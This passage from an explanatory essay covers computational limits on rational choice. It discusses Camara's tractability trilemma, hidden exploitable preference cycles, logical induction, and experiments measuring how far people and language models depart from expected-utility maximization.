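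An agent whose utility function is a sum of separate terms, each rising with money, takes every shared ticket, because each is twice as likely to pay as its alternative. This gives it a 2 in 102 chance of $100, which is worth 0.20 under the square-root goal. The best choice, one shared ticket and 99 separate ones, yields $1 in all but one of the states and is worth 0.99. The agent does worse as the number of components increases.

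| Components | Expected payoff from bracketing | Best expected payoff | Share achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 57% |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 2% |

A cleverer agent might maximize a function that links some components, but by Theorem 2 it can't link many. If its graph has so few lines that 20 colors are enough to give joined nodes different colors, then at least 500 of 10,000 components share a color. The agent values those 500 separately, and a menu built only from them limits it to about 9 percent of the best payoff. An agent whose utility function treats money from these components as bad does even worse, because it would choose no ticket over a ticket.

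As n grows, the guaranteed share falls to zero for every tractable rule that satisfies the axioms. This part of the theorem assumes NP ⊄ P/poly, meaning that no polynomial-time method can solve NP-hard problems, even with the kind of hint described above. This assumption is stronger than P ≠ NP but weaker than the one used in Theorem 2.

A simple greedy rule that violates the axioms does much better. It goes through the components in order and, for each one, picks the alternative that adds the most expected payoff to what it has already chosen, as if later components would pay nothing. On the menu above, it takes a shared ticket first. A second shared ticket would raise the payoff in two states from 1 to √2, a total gain of 0.83, while a separate ticket would raise the payoff in one state from 0 to 1. The rule therefore takes separate tickets from then on, which is the best possible choice.

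Camara proves that the greedy rule gets at least half of the best expected payoff if the goal never falls as the components rise and has diminishing returns. Suppose we replace the choices in the best combination one at a time with the greedy ones. Because of diminishing returns, each replacement lowers the expected payoff by at most the amount the greedy choice added when the rule made it. The total loss is therefore no more than the greedy rule's whole expected payoff, so the best combination is worth at most twice as much.

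In the worst case, the greedy rule achieves about half the best possible expected utility. Suppose a coin lands tails 51 percent of the time, and the agent wants at least one piece of fruit. It can get an apple on either heads or tails, but a pear only on tails. The greedy rule takes the apple on tails, because tails is slightly more likely, and this leaves the agent with a 51 percent chance of fruit. Taking the apple on heads and the pear on tails would have made fruit certain.

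Camara calls the result a trilemma. For many goals, an agent can't be fast, satisfy the axioms, and do well all at once. It can be fast and satisfy the axioms, be fast and do fairly well, or satisfy the axioms and do as well as possible.

### How far the trilemma reaches

The conflict doesn't arise for someone who wants only the largest expected total, because they lose nothing by bracketing. Camara's proof covers symmetric goals that always rise with each component, have diminishing returns, and grow more slowly than the number of components by at least some fixed power. The square root of total income is one such goal.

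Goals that require several things at once don't have diminishing returns, and the greedy rule can fail completely on them. If utility is x₁·x₂ and the agent assumes the second component will be zero, every choice for the first appears to yield zero utility. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a good fast rule exists for such goals.

The share guaranteed in the worst case may be a poor measure of how well an agent does, so Camara also makes a stronger comparison. An agent can run any fast rule that satisfies the axioms alongside the greedy rule, then choose whichever result is better by its real goal. For the goals the theorem covers, this combined rule is still fast, never does worse on a product menu than the original rule, and always gets at least half of the best payoff. The only drawback of switching to it is the extra computing.

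How much the trilemma weakens the coherence argument depends on which axiom the agent gives up. Camara explains that the greedy rule can be described as maximizing a ranking in which earlier components take absolute priority over later ones. Such a ranking violates only continuity, the one axiom that agents can violate without being exposed to any known money pump. If the trilemma forced agents to give up only continuity, it would do little to weaken the coherence argument.

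But an agent that followed this ranking everywhere would do very badly on menus of two lotteries. It would take a 1 percent chance of fruit from the first component over certain fruit from the second. Camara's guarantee of one half applies only to product menus. On a menu of two lotteries, a sensible agent would simply compare the expected payoffs, which is easy. In the coin example, it would choose the apple on heads with the pear over the apple on tails with the pear when offered only those two, but would choose the second combination from the product menu that contains both. No ranking of the options, continuous or not, is consistent with both choices.

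Camara also points to rules that perform better but depart further from the axioms. The combined rule violates a standard consistency condition on choices from different menus. For the goal of getting at least one piece of fruit, a randomized rule guarantees about 63 percent of the best payoff on average, but its choices from the same menu can vary.

### Worst cases and Turing machines

Camara models the agent as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. In *Tractable Choice*, a 2023 summary of the work, Camara responds to the objection that people aren't Turing machines by saying that the theorems require only that people can't quickly solve problems that computer scientists believe to be hard. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument also requires only this assumption.

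Another objection is that the theorems concern worst cases. Camara imagines a method that takes a minute on 99 percent of menus and a year on the rest. A busy agent could stop after a minute and, if it has no answer yet, pick something inferior. This is tractable and may be a sensible way to choose, but it doesn't satisfy the expected-utility axioms, which require the best choice on every menu. Camara concludes that people who dislike worst-case analysis should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality rather than a different definition of tractability.

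That is correct as a point about definitions, but an agent that maximizes on 99 percent of menus will still look like a maximizer to most observers.

Camara is more cautious about theorists who assume that people maximize on whichever menus their model includes. One can always patch a fast rule to give the best answer on any finite list of menus by storing the answers. But checking the list takes time that the agent could have spent on other menus, and the theorist has to explain why the agent would prepare for these menus rather than others.

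### Why finite purchase records are no exception

Camara's theorems rule out most utility functions for fast agents, but they don't contradict Echenique, Golovin and Wierman's theorem about finite purchase records. An observer with only a finite record can always switch to an easier utility function that fits the record. Camara starts from the agent's whole choice rule, including its choice from every possible pair of lotteries. Those choices determine the utility function completely, apart from its zero point and unit, so there is no easier function to switch to.

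A finite record of good choices cannot show that an agent's choice rule is intractable, because a fast rule could have made the same choices by looking up stored answers.

Even so, if we assume that an investor treats all sources of income alike and that P differs from NP, a single easy choice can show that the investor is sometimes extremely slow or sometimes fails to maximize. For example, the investor might be offered two gambles on a coin toss. In the first, assets A and B both pay $1 on heads and nothing on tails. In the second, A pays $1 on heads and B pays $1 on tails. An investor who would give up a cent to have the second gamble cares whether the assets pay together, so no sum of separate terms for A and B explains the choice. Theorem 1 then implies that one of the two problems occurs on some menus, but the choice doesn't show which menus.

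### What pressure to perform would favor

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies Camara's work to AI and concludes that, for a large class of utility functions, agents can't tractably comply with the axioms and must maximize only approximately. This conflates complying with the axioms and choosing well. A fast agent can always comply by maximizing a simpler function than the one it cares about, but for many goals it can't comply and still be sure of doing reasonably well.

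The difference matters for the coherence argument, which relies on training and competition to remove inconsistencies. An AI system might make thousands of linked decisions at once, such as how to spread money over many risky projects, while its developers reward it for results with diminishing returns. If the system starts out bracketing narrowly, it satisfies the axioms. Changing it to also build a second plan step by step, and to carry out the better of the two, would never lower its expected score on a product menu and would sometimes raise it a great deal. Training for results should favor that change and so push the system away from the axioms, since no utility function would explain the new system's choices on every menu.

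This inference depends on a pressure that exists only if training includes menus on which ignoring the links between decisions causes losses. With a handful of components the loss may be small or nonexistent, and with ten it was 43 percent even on a menu designed to be difficult. The inference also assumes that the system's utility depends only on outcomes. A utility function of the kind Shah describes, which rewards a system for following its own policy, would fit the new system as well as the old one.

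The new system would still be pursuing its goal. It violates the axioms because it gets more of what its developers reward, and an observer who knew the goal could predict that it would achieve at least half of what is possible on every menu of this kind. The trilemma therefore counts against the coherence argument's strong conclusion that capable systems maximize exactly on every menu, but it is compatible with the weaker conclusion that they come fairly close.

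## Whether an inconsistency matters if nobody can find it

The greedy agent in Camara's trilemma violates the axioms, but this costs it money only if it gets certain offers in a certain order. In the earlier money pump, a dean who knew the professor's preferences made such offers. Someone who didn't know the agent's preferences would have to search for a series of trades that loses the agent money, and searching takes computation. The computational limits that make an agent inconsistent may therefore also stop others from exploiting it.

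### A cycle behind a password

Suppose an agent trades three kinds of contract, A, B and C. Each contract has a 128-bit serial number, and the agent only swaps contracts that have the same number. For almost all serial numbers, the agent prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. For one secret number, it prefers C to A instead, and will pay a dollar for each trade from A to C, C to B and B back to A.

Someone who knows the number can collect $3 per lap until the agent runs out of money. Anyone else has to guess among 2¹²⁸ possible numbers and would need about 2¹²⁷ guesses on average. At a billion guesses a second, that would take about 5 × 10²¹ years, or some 400 billion times the age of the universe.

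The search takes this long because a wrong guess gives no hint of the right number. If the agent hesitated a little longer whenever the first few digits were right, an exploiter could work out the number digit by digit, in a few hundred tries at most.

Even someone who read the agent's program might not find the number. The agent could store only a scrambled version of it, as computer systems do with passwords, then scramble the number on each contract it is offered and compare the two. If the scrambling is hard to reverse, the agent itself doesn't know which contracts it has circular preferences about. An agent that can rewrite its own program could still delete the check without learning the number, but it would have little reason to do so.

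This agent violates transitivity, and no utility function fits its complete choice rule. It also shows that "exploitable" in the coherence argument can mean either that a losing series of trades exists or that someone will find it. Bales's first premise, Exploitability, claims only that such a series exists for agents that violate the axioms. One exists for this agent, but nobody will find it unless the number leaks. If the second premise, Avoidance, means that capable systems have no losing series, this agent is a reason to doubt it, since neither competition nor training would remove the flaw. If Avoidance means only that nobody will exploit capable systems, it is more plausible, but it no longer implies that they satisfy the axioms.

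### Finding cycles in a record

Cycles are much easier to find in a list of choices an agent has already made. A computer can quickly check 1,000 purchases for contradictions, but measuring how serious the contradictions are can be much harder.

Recall the shopper who bought rice and beans. In the version where her choices conflict, she spent $8 in week 1 when the other basket cost $7, and $17 in week 2 when the other basket cost $16. She passed up a saving of 12.5 percent the first time and about 6 percent the second. Economists have several ways to score such a record:

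- Afriat's index finds the smallest percentage saving that an observer has to ignore, in every purchase alike, to remove all contradictions. Here it is about 6 percent, so her score is 94 percent.
- Varian's index allows a different percentage for each purchase and makes these allowances as small as possible overall.
- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest number of purchases that one can keep without a contradiction. Here it is one.

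In *Goodness of fit measures for revealed preference tests*, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues give a fast exact method for computing Afriat's index but prove that computing Varian's is NP-hard. They also prove that, unless P equals NP, no fast method for the Houtman–Maks index can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the correct value.

The proof translates a problem about networks into a shopping record. Suppose we want to find the largest group of people in a town who are all strangers. We invent a shopper who makes one purchase for each resident. On Ann's day, the shopper buys one unit of Ann's good for $1. That day, the goods of people Ann knows cost a cent each, and everyone else's cost $2. If Ann knows Bob, the shopper could have bought Bob's good for a cent on Ann's day and Ann's good for a cent on Bob's day, so the two purchases contradict each other. If Ann and Bob are strangers,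 the shopper couldn't have afforded either one's good on the other's day, so the purchases are consistent. Finding the largest set of purchases without a contradiction therefore means finding the largest group of strangers, which is NP-hard.

An auditor can quickly prove that an agent has been inconsistent, but may be unable to work out the smallest number of choices that could account for the inconsistency. The auditor can also find only the cycles that the record contains, so the agent with the password would pass every audit unless someone had happened to offer it contracts with the secret number.

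### Finding sure losses in forecasts

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) searched the forecasts of 15 language models for Dutch books, or sets of bets on which the model is sure to lose. They gave each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked for the chance that the next day's return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a separate session.

In one case, a model gave a 40.00 percent chance of a return within one standard deviation below zero, and a 38.33 percent chance of one within one standard deviation above zero. It gave 81.67 percent for the whole range, although the two parts add up to only 78.33 percent. At prices matching these probabilities, someone who bought a ticket that pays $1 on each part and sold one on the whole range would make 3.34 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1 cents per dollar at stake.

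A linear program, the same type of problem as Simon's diet problem, finds the most profitable set of bets. The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents per dollar for the most coherent model to about 20 cents for the least coherent. This profit rose when the questions linked two stocks or several days, and adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase it tenfold.

Nobody was trading with these models, but *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model makes purchases for someone and its choices cycle, a counterparty can use the cycle to take that person's money. It also finds that models' preferences change with how the options are presented. An exploiter needs little computation to try different presentations of the same options.

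A Dutch book becomes harder to find as the events become more interconnected. Andrews and Sarkar divided each day's return into four ranges, so four days have 256 possible outcomes. Thirty days would have about 10¹⁸, too many to list in a linear program.

In general, an exploiter may have to solve an NP-hard problem to know whether a profit is certain. Suppose each letter in a satisfiability puzzle stands for an event, such as rain in a particular city. The puzzle has 100 clauses, and a forecaster considers each one 99.5 percent likely to be true. A ticket that pays $1 if a given clause is false then costs half a cent, and a full set costs 50 cents. If no combination of outcomes makes all the clauses true, at least one ticket pays, so the set guarantees a profit of at least 50 cents. If some combination does, the buyer may lose all 50 cents. The buyer therefore can't know whether the profit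 is certain without finding out whether the puzzle has a solution.

### Betting on a digit of pi

Whether the puzzle has a solution is a matter of logic, so settling it requires no observation of the weather. According to standard probability theory, the forecaster should already have known the answer. In the theory, a person's confidence adds up to 100 percent across all the ways the world could be. A logical truth holds in all of them, so the person has to be certain of it. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

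*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, meaning that the claim can't be false while "1 + 1 = 2" is true. A coherent reasoner must be at least as confident of anything a statement implies as of the statement itself, so it must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

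Someone who hasn't calculated the digit would more naturally give the claim a 10 percent chance, but that exposes them to a Dutch book with a single bet. Anyone who has calculated the digit can buy a ticket from them for 11 cents that is certain to pay $1 if the digit is a 7, or sell them a worthless ticket for 9 cents if it isn't. The only way to be safe from every such bet is to calculate the digit.

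Savage saw that this was a problem for his own theory. *Slightly more realistic personal probability* (1967; republished online in 2012), by the philosopher Ian Hacking, opens with a passage in which Savage observes that the theory requires the calculation even if "the cost of computation were more than the prize involved". In such a case, a sensible person may prefer not to work out the answer, like the player in the primality game who does best to pass.

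Hacking proposed weaker rules, under which a possibility counts for a person until they rule it out by observation or reasoning, even if it is logically impossible. A set of bets shows that someone is irrational only if it loses money in every possibility they haven't ruled out. Someone who hasn't calculated the digit can therefore give each value from 0 to 9 a 10 percent chance. Once a person proves that one statement implies another, they must give the second at least as high a probability as the first.

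These rules are easier to follow, but they allow too much. A person could be 97 percent sure, for no reason, that a very distant digit of pi is a 9, and would break no rule until someone calculated that digit. Garrabrant and colleagues object that relaxing the requirement until a proof arrives doesn't settle which probabilities are reasonable before then.

### Prices that no fast trader can beat

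Garrabrant and colleagues answer that question by limiting the exploiter's computing power. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a daily market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents represents a probability of 30 percent. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction adds to a list of proved statements. The reasoner has to buy and sell at its listed prices but may change them every day.

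A trader is a program that produces a set of buy and sell orders for each day. It is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce the orders for day n grows at most polynomially with n. On each day, the trader has a net worth under every assignment of truth and falsehood to statements that fits what deduction has proved so far. The trader exploits the market if these net worths, taken over all days, have a lower bound but no upper bound. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits them.

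Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If a proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5. After that, it gains 50 cents every day forever, so these prices fail the criterion.

Traders can also profit from statements that nobody will ever prove or disprove. Suppose "X or Y" is provable, but neither X nor Y is. A trader buys ten shares of X at 20 cents each and ten of Y at 30 cents each, for a total of $5. Once "X or Y" is proved, the shares are worth at least $10 under every assignment of truth values consistent with it. If the prices didn't change, the trader could repeat this without limit.

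The criterion is weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because it allows any limited loss and excludes traders that need too much computing time. But it still constrains prices strongly. If no fast method predicts distant digits of pi, and the market keeps pricing the claim "this digit is a 7" below 9 cents, a trader can buy shares that pay $1 about one time in ten and gain more than a cent per share on average. It can limit its risk by waiting for earlier shares to pay out before buying many more. The price must therefore settle near 10 cents, as seemed sensible at the start.

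Similar arguments show that if a fast program generates an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new one close to $1, often long before a proof appears. In the limit, the prices form a coherent probability distribution.

Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that a computer can produce such prices. Their algorithm combines the orders of a growing number of fast traders and looks each day for prices at which the combination gains almost nothing. Such prices must exist even for a statement like "my price today is below 50 cents". If traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other, no price would balance their orders. The definition therefore requires orders to change gradually with the price, so that somewhere between a price at which traders buy and one at which they sell, they do neither.

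The criterion is stricter in one way than asking whether anybody could find an inconsistency. Suppose the market's only error was to keep pricing provable statements at 50 cents if they mentioned one secret 128-digit number. One of the fast traders has that number built into its program and would make unlimited gains, even though nobody could identify that trader. A market that satisfies the criterion must eventually correct those prices. A fixed password therefore gives no lasting protection here, although it protected the agent with the contracts from any exploiter who had to guess it.

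### What logical induction leaves out

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the work, describes logical induction as a partial solution. One major limitation is its speed. No polynomial-time trader can exploit the algorithm, but *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* calls it "extremely slow" because every possible trader of that kind takes part in its market.

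The criterion also sets no deadline. A reasoner can lose any finite amount of money, or hold absurd beliefs for a million days, and still meet the criterion if it improves later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable formula gives, for every provable statement, a day after which its price will stay close to $1. Such a formula would give a general method for deciding which statements are provable, and no such method exists for theories that can describe computer programs.

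An agent that urgently needs to know whether a particular statement is true also can't direct the algorithm to work on it. And good probabilities aren't enough to make a good choice. In Camara's model, the agent already knows every probability, and the hard part is finding the best combination of tickets. One could extend the approach to repeated decisions by having an agent keep testing every fast strategy that comes with a high estimate of its rewards, and follow those whose estimates prove accurate. But this, too, would guarantee good results only in the long run.

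Logical induction shows that a limited reasoner can meet a reasonable standard of coherence, which is to be safe from exploitation by limited opponents. Such a reasoner still violates the standard axioms on any particular day, so this standard replaces exact coherence rather than offering a way to reach it.

### Circles that humans can't see

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky writes that if a powerful AI goes in circles because avoiding them is too hard to compute, "we won't see that either with our tiny human brains". He suggests that it may then make sense, from a human perspective, to treat the AI as if its preferences were coherent.

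The agent with the password fits this description well. An observer who doesn't know the password can treat the agent as a maximizer, and the hidden cycle will almost certainly never cause a wrong prediction. That is a good reason for someone with less computing power than an AI to use the simpler description when forecasting what the AI will do.

Being unable to find an inconsistency in an AI's choices isn't a reason to think that the AI is an exact maximizer. A cycle is part of the AI's choice rule whether or not anyone notices it, and an observer who knew the cycle would predict the AI's choices better. Yudkowsky's remark therefore supports a claim about which description is useful to us, but it doesn't prove the strong conclusion of the coherence argument.

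The remark also depends on the assumption that an inconsistency too hard for the AI to avoid is too hard for us to notice. This is often false, because a person can start from the answer and construct the problem. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes in an instant, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from the product in any reasonable time. Suppose someone shows an AI the product and asks what it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the smaller prime ends in 7. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so an AI that can't factor the number should say about 25 cents. The person who chose the primes knows whether the ticket is worth $1 or nothing, and can make a sure profit by buying or selling it at that price. Large quantum computers could factor such numbers, but the same trick works with any problem that is easy to construct from its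 answer and hard to solve.

Observers have other advantages. They can look back over a record of choices, where cycles are quick to find, and they can choose which menus to offer. Anyone who offered Camara's greedy agent both fruit menus described earlier would see that its choices conflict. An observer may also get lucky, as Mary did when she saw how John could afford a car.

### Losses without an exploiter

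An inconsistent agent can lose things it wants even if nobody is looking for its mistakes. Yudkowsky's example is Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange.

| Trade | Gives up | Receives | Left with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 apples | 2 oranges | 0 apples, 3 oranges |
| 2 | 1 orange | 2 apples | 2 apples, 2 oranges |
| 3 | 1 orange | 3 apples | 5 apples, 1 orange |

Alice could have kept three more apples by staying at home. Her trading partners could have been three strangers who each wanted some fruit and knew nothing about the other trades. She would have lost the apples even if none of them noticed that her exchange rates were inconsistent.

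An inconsistency can do harm even when no trader profits from it. Robert, the hospital administrator, can pay $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, or $10,000 for hygiene training for nurses that should save 100 people. If he pays for the transplant and has no money left for the training, 99 more people die than necessary.

An inconsistency that is hard to find therefore spares an agent only the losses that depend on someone finding it. The agent with the password is safe because it will almost never encounter the secret number in ordinary life. But a delivery robot on a needlessly long route burns extra fuel every day, even if the shortest route is too hard for anyone to find.

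Competition and training can correct one of these losses but not the other. If a rival hospital tries the hygiene training, it will save more lives on the same budget, and others can copy it without understanding what was inconsistent about Robert's spending. But as with Friedman's firms, neither competition nor training can favor a delivery route that nobody has found, so that loss can continue indefinitely.

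How much of this inconsistency stays hidden depends partly on who is looking for it. Traders who can't find a flaw today may be able to exploit it once they have better algorithms or more computing power, and they could exploit the agent with the password if someone sold them the number.

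## How people and AI systems choose when problems get harder

The theorems imply that fast agents must sometimes fall short of maximizing, but they don't establish how far short people and language models fall on the problems they meet. Only experiments can determine that, and they need a measure of the shortfall. Afriat's index and its relatives measure how far a record of purchases is from fitting any utility function. Expected-utility maximization is a stricter condition, so a record can have a perfect Afriat score and still be far from satisfying it.

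### Measuring the distance from expected utility

Echenique, Imai and Saito (2021), in *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization*, propose an index for this purpose. They suppose that a buyer always maximizes the expected value of one utility function, which never favors risk, but may misjudge the odds by a different amount in each purchase. The index, e, is the smallest number that lets this account explain every purchase while keeping each misjudgment within the limits

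1/(1 + e) ≤ (odds the buyer acts on) ÷ (true odds) ≤ 1 + e

If the index e is 0, the purchases fit expected utility exactly. If e is 1, some purchase makes sense only if the buyer was wrong about the odds by a factor of two. Echenique and colleagues prove that e is the same whether the buyer misreads the odds or the prices.

In the earlier example, a person bets on a fair coin by buying 10 heads tickets at 60 cents each and 5 tails tickets at 40 cents each. A risk-averse or risk-neutral person buys more of the expensive ticket only if they think its odds are at least as high as its relative price, which is 60 to 40, or 1.5. The true odds are 1, so e is at least 0.5. It is exactly 0.5, because a risk-neutral person who thought heads 60 percent likely would be content with this purchase. The Afriat score is still 100 percent.

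The index also detects conflicts between purchases that look sensible separately. Suppose tails tickets always cost $1. On Monday heads tickets cost $2, and a woman buys 5 heads and 6 tails. On Tuesday heads tickets cost $1.50, and she buys 4 heads and 9 tails. Her Afriat score is again perfect, because she couldn't have afforded Tuesday's tickets on Monday. But she shifted toward tails when heads tickets became cheaper. To explain both purchases with one utility function, an observer has to suppose that she misjudged the odds by a factor of about 1.15 each day, in opposite directions, so e is about 0.15.

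Echenique and colleagues calculated the index, e, for 3,719 people from one Dutch and two American online experiments. Each person divided a budget between two accounts 25 times, at different prices, knowing that a fair draw would decide which account paid out. The median e was 2.7 in the Dutch experiment and 2.5 and 2.1 in the American ones. The typical participant therefore made at least one choice that fits expected utility only if they treated the fair draw as giving one account at least a 75 percent chance. Some participants' choices fitted a utility function perfectly, but their values of e varied as much as everyone else's. A common mistake was to put more money into the more expensive account, although both were equally likely to pay. Younger people and those who did better on reasoning tests were closer to expected utility.

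One bad choice can determine the whole index, but the general pattern stayed the same when Echenique and colleagues dropped each person's worst one or two choices. They also tested whether people who maximized expected utility but misread prices could have made these choices. Even under the assumptions least favorable to expected utility, they could reject it for at most 30 percent of the Dutch participants and 11 and 21 percent of those in the two American samples. The experiment tests whether some expected-utility function fits a person's choices, not whether a particular one does. The choices also required no hard computation, since each one meant picking a point on a line.

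### Shopping with two budgets

*Revealing choice bracketing* (Ellis and Freeman, 2024) tests whether people notice that two choices belong together. About 300 people at two Canadian laboratories each took part in one of three versions of the experiment, in which they divided money between risky assets, divided money between two strangers, or bought imaginary apples and oranges. Each person made five decisions, some of which had two parts with separate budgets. Payment depended on the total from both parts.

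In the shopping version, the experimenters set the utility function themselves by paying each participant

⅖ × (√apples + √oranges)² dollars

One decision had two parts. In the first, the shopper had 30 tokens, and apples and oranges cost 3 tokens each. In the second, the shopper had 24 tokens, and apples cost 3 and oranges 2. A narrow bracketer finds the best purchase for each part separately, while a broad bracketer looks for the best combined purchase across both parts.

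| Bracketing | First part | Second part | Total | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 5 apples, 5 oranges | 4 apples, 6 oranges | 9 apples, 11 oranges | $15.96 |
| Broad | 10 apples | 12 oranges | 10 apples, 12 oranges | $17.56 |

The broad bracketer buys oranges only where they are cheap and ends up with more of both fruits.

In the other two versions, Ellis and Freeman did not assume what people's tastes were, so they tested whether any utility function could fit the choices. They repeated some parts in different decisions. A narrow bracketer should choose the same way in a repeated part whatever the other parts of the decision are, while a broad bracketer should adjust to them.

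Across the three versions, 40 to 43 percent of participants made choices consistent with narrow bracketing and 0 to 16 percent with broad bracketing, allowing for small errors. Ellis and Freeman then assigned each person to the model that described them best, penalizing models that allow many different patterns of choice. This method classified 74 percent of people as bracketing narrowly, 13 percent broadly and 6 percent somewhere in between. In a July 2023 draft, they report that broad bracketing was most common in the shopping version, at 27 percent, and least common with risky assets, at 2 percent. In the shopping version, people who bracketed narrowly earned $1.34 less on average from a two-part decision than those who bracketed broadly.

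About a third of the participants passed the study's strictest test of narrow bracketing, which is more than chance can explain. Ellis and Freeman calculate that random choices would pass it about once in a million times in the asset and sharing versions, even with one error allowed.

Avoidance of extreme choices, such as spending a whole budget on apples, isn't the whole explanation for narrow bracketing. A broad bracketer had to make one extreme choice in one of the two-part shopping decisions and two in the other, but about equally many people matched broad bracketing in each. Inattention isn't the whole explanation either. In an online version with risky assets, 102 people had to click on separate tabs to see the two parts. Only 28 looked at both before settling their choices in both two-part decisions, and 21 of those 28 still bracketed narrowly.

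Whether a narrow bracketer counts as a maximizer depends on whether the utility function scores the total or each part separately. A shopper who takes 9 apples and 11 oranges when 10 and 12 were available cannot be maximizing any function that increases with the total of each fruit. The choice is consistent with a function that scores each part separately and adds the scores. The narrow bracketers therefore maximized some utility function, but not the one that determined their pay.

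Camara's theorem predicts this form of behavior for fast agents that satisfy the axioms, but it can't explain the narrow bracketing here, because the shopping decision above offered only about 140 combinations and participants had a table showing the payment for every total. People may bracket narrowly in a problem this small out of habit, or because combining the parts seems like too much trouble.

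### Filling a knapsack

The knapsack problem is to find the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight cases of it on a computer, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total weight and value of the items selected so far. Participants earned more the closer they came to the best possible value.

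They found the best set in 37 percent of attempts, while trial and error would have found it in about 10 percent. But their average answer was worth 97.4 percent as much as the best one, compared with 85.3 percent for a knapsack filled at random.

Murawski and Bossaerts then related success to the difficulty of each case for a computer. One of their measures starts from the greedy method, which keeps adding the item with the most value per unit of weight that still fits. Suppose the limit is 10 kilograms. Item A weighs 6 kilograms and is worth $10, while B and C each weigh 5 kilograms and are worth $8. The greedy method takes A, because it has the most value per kilogram, and then nothing else fits. But if someone first puts B in the knapsack, the greedy method adds C, for a total of $16. The difficulty of this case is 1, the number of items someone has to choose correctly before the greedy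 method can complete the best selection. A computer using this approach has to try every starting combination of that size, so the amount of computation grows quickly with the difficulty.

People found the best set less often as this number rose and when there were more items. Success rates ranged from 3 percent in the hardest case to 74 percent in the easiest. In their first few moves, participants tended to add the items with the most value per unit of weight, as the greedy method does. They then tried replacing items and kept searching long after their answers had stopped improving.

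But the average value of people's answers stayed between 95.8 and 99.0 percent of the best value in all eight cases, and was higher in the cases that fewer people solved. An observer who predicted that participants would pick the best set would have been wrong most of the time, and more often on hard cases, but would have been right on average in every case if they had predicted only that participants would get within about 5 percent of the best value. A set's value was also a poor guide to its contents, since the more valuable sets were only slightly more similar to the best set than the less valuable ones were.

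These averages are rough because they come from only 20 people and eight cases. Participants were paid for getting close to the optimum, so once they had a good answer, they had little reason to look for the exact one.

In *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022) addressed the second problem by asking yes-or-no questions, which allow no partial credit. Some participants had 40 seconds to decide whether a route through 20 cities could be shorter than a given length. Others had 110 seconds to decide whether a satisfiability puzzle with five letters and three statements per clause had a solution. A third group, from an earlier study, had 25 seconds to decide whether some selection from six items could reach a target value within a weight limit. The groups answered correctly 85, 87 and 83 percent of the time.

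Franco and colleagues used the same measure of difficulty for all three problems. A logic puzzle with few clauses for its number of letters almost always has a solution, while one with many almost never does. Computers take longest, on average, with puzzles in between, about half of which have solutions. Route and knapsack problems have a similar middle region, where the target is neither clearly easy nor clearly impossible to reach.

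In all three problems, people made more mistakes in that middle region. In the two where they could answer early, they also spent longer on these cases than on clearly easy-to-satisfy ones. Predicting this did not require knowing which strategy the participants used. The finding fits van Rooij's view that difficulty is a property of the problem and not just of a particular way of solving it.

Both experiments give people a goal and use problems from NP-hard families. Five letters have only 32 possible settings and six items only 64 possible selections, so a computer could check them all instantly. *Not so smart?*, a study of "smart" drugs that reused the larger knapsack problems, reports that they had no more than 12 items, which allows at most 4,096 selections. People make mistakes on problems of this size because they have limited memory and do arithmetic slowly, not because the problems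 are NP-hard. The experiments show that the features that make a problem hard for computers also make it hard for people, even at sizes a computer can easily handle.

### The preferences that language models state

Most of the evidence about language models comes from asking them what they prefer. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these outcomes to 23 models and asked each model to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

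They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which measures how much its utility fluctuates. The model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and each has a variance of one half, the formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose the first about 84 percent of the time.

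This function can fail to fit a model's choices, unlike Shah's, which fits any behavior. It has only two adjustable numbers per outcome to account for 124,750 possible pairs of outcomes, and Mazeika and colleagues tested it on comparisons they hadn't used to fit it. Its predictions were more accurate for more capable models, with capability measured by a general-knowledge test called MMLU. Those models also had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose at random within each pair, a quarter of all groups of three outcomes would form a circle, but for the largest models the figure was below 1 percent.

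Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models' preferences fit expected utility. They compared a model's utility for a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average of its utilities for the two outcomes. The gap was smaller in more capable models, including when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself. For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be close to the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic candidate winning, weighted by its estimates of their chances.

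The fitted utilities predicted open-ended answers less well. When asked questions such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 percent of the time. That is much better than chance when there are many options, but the utility function still mispredicted a large share of answers.

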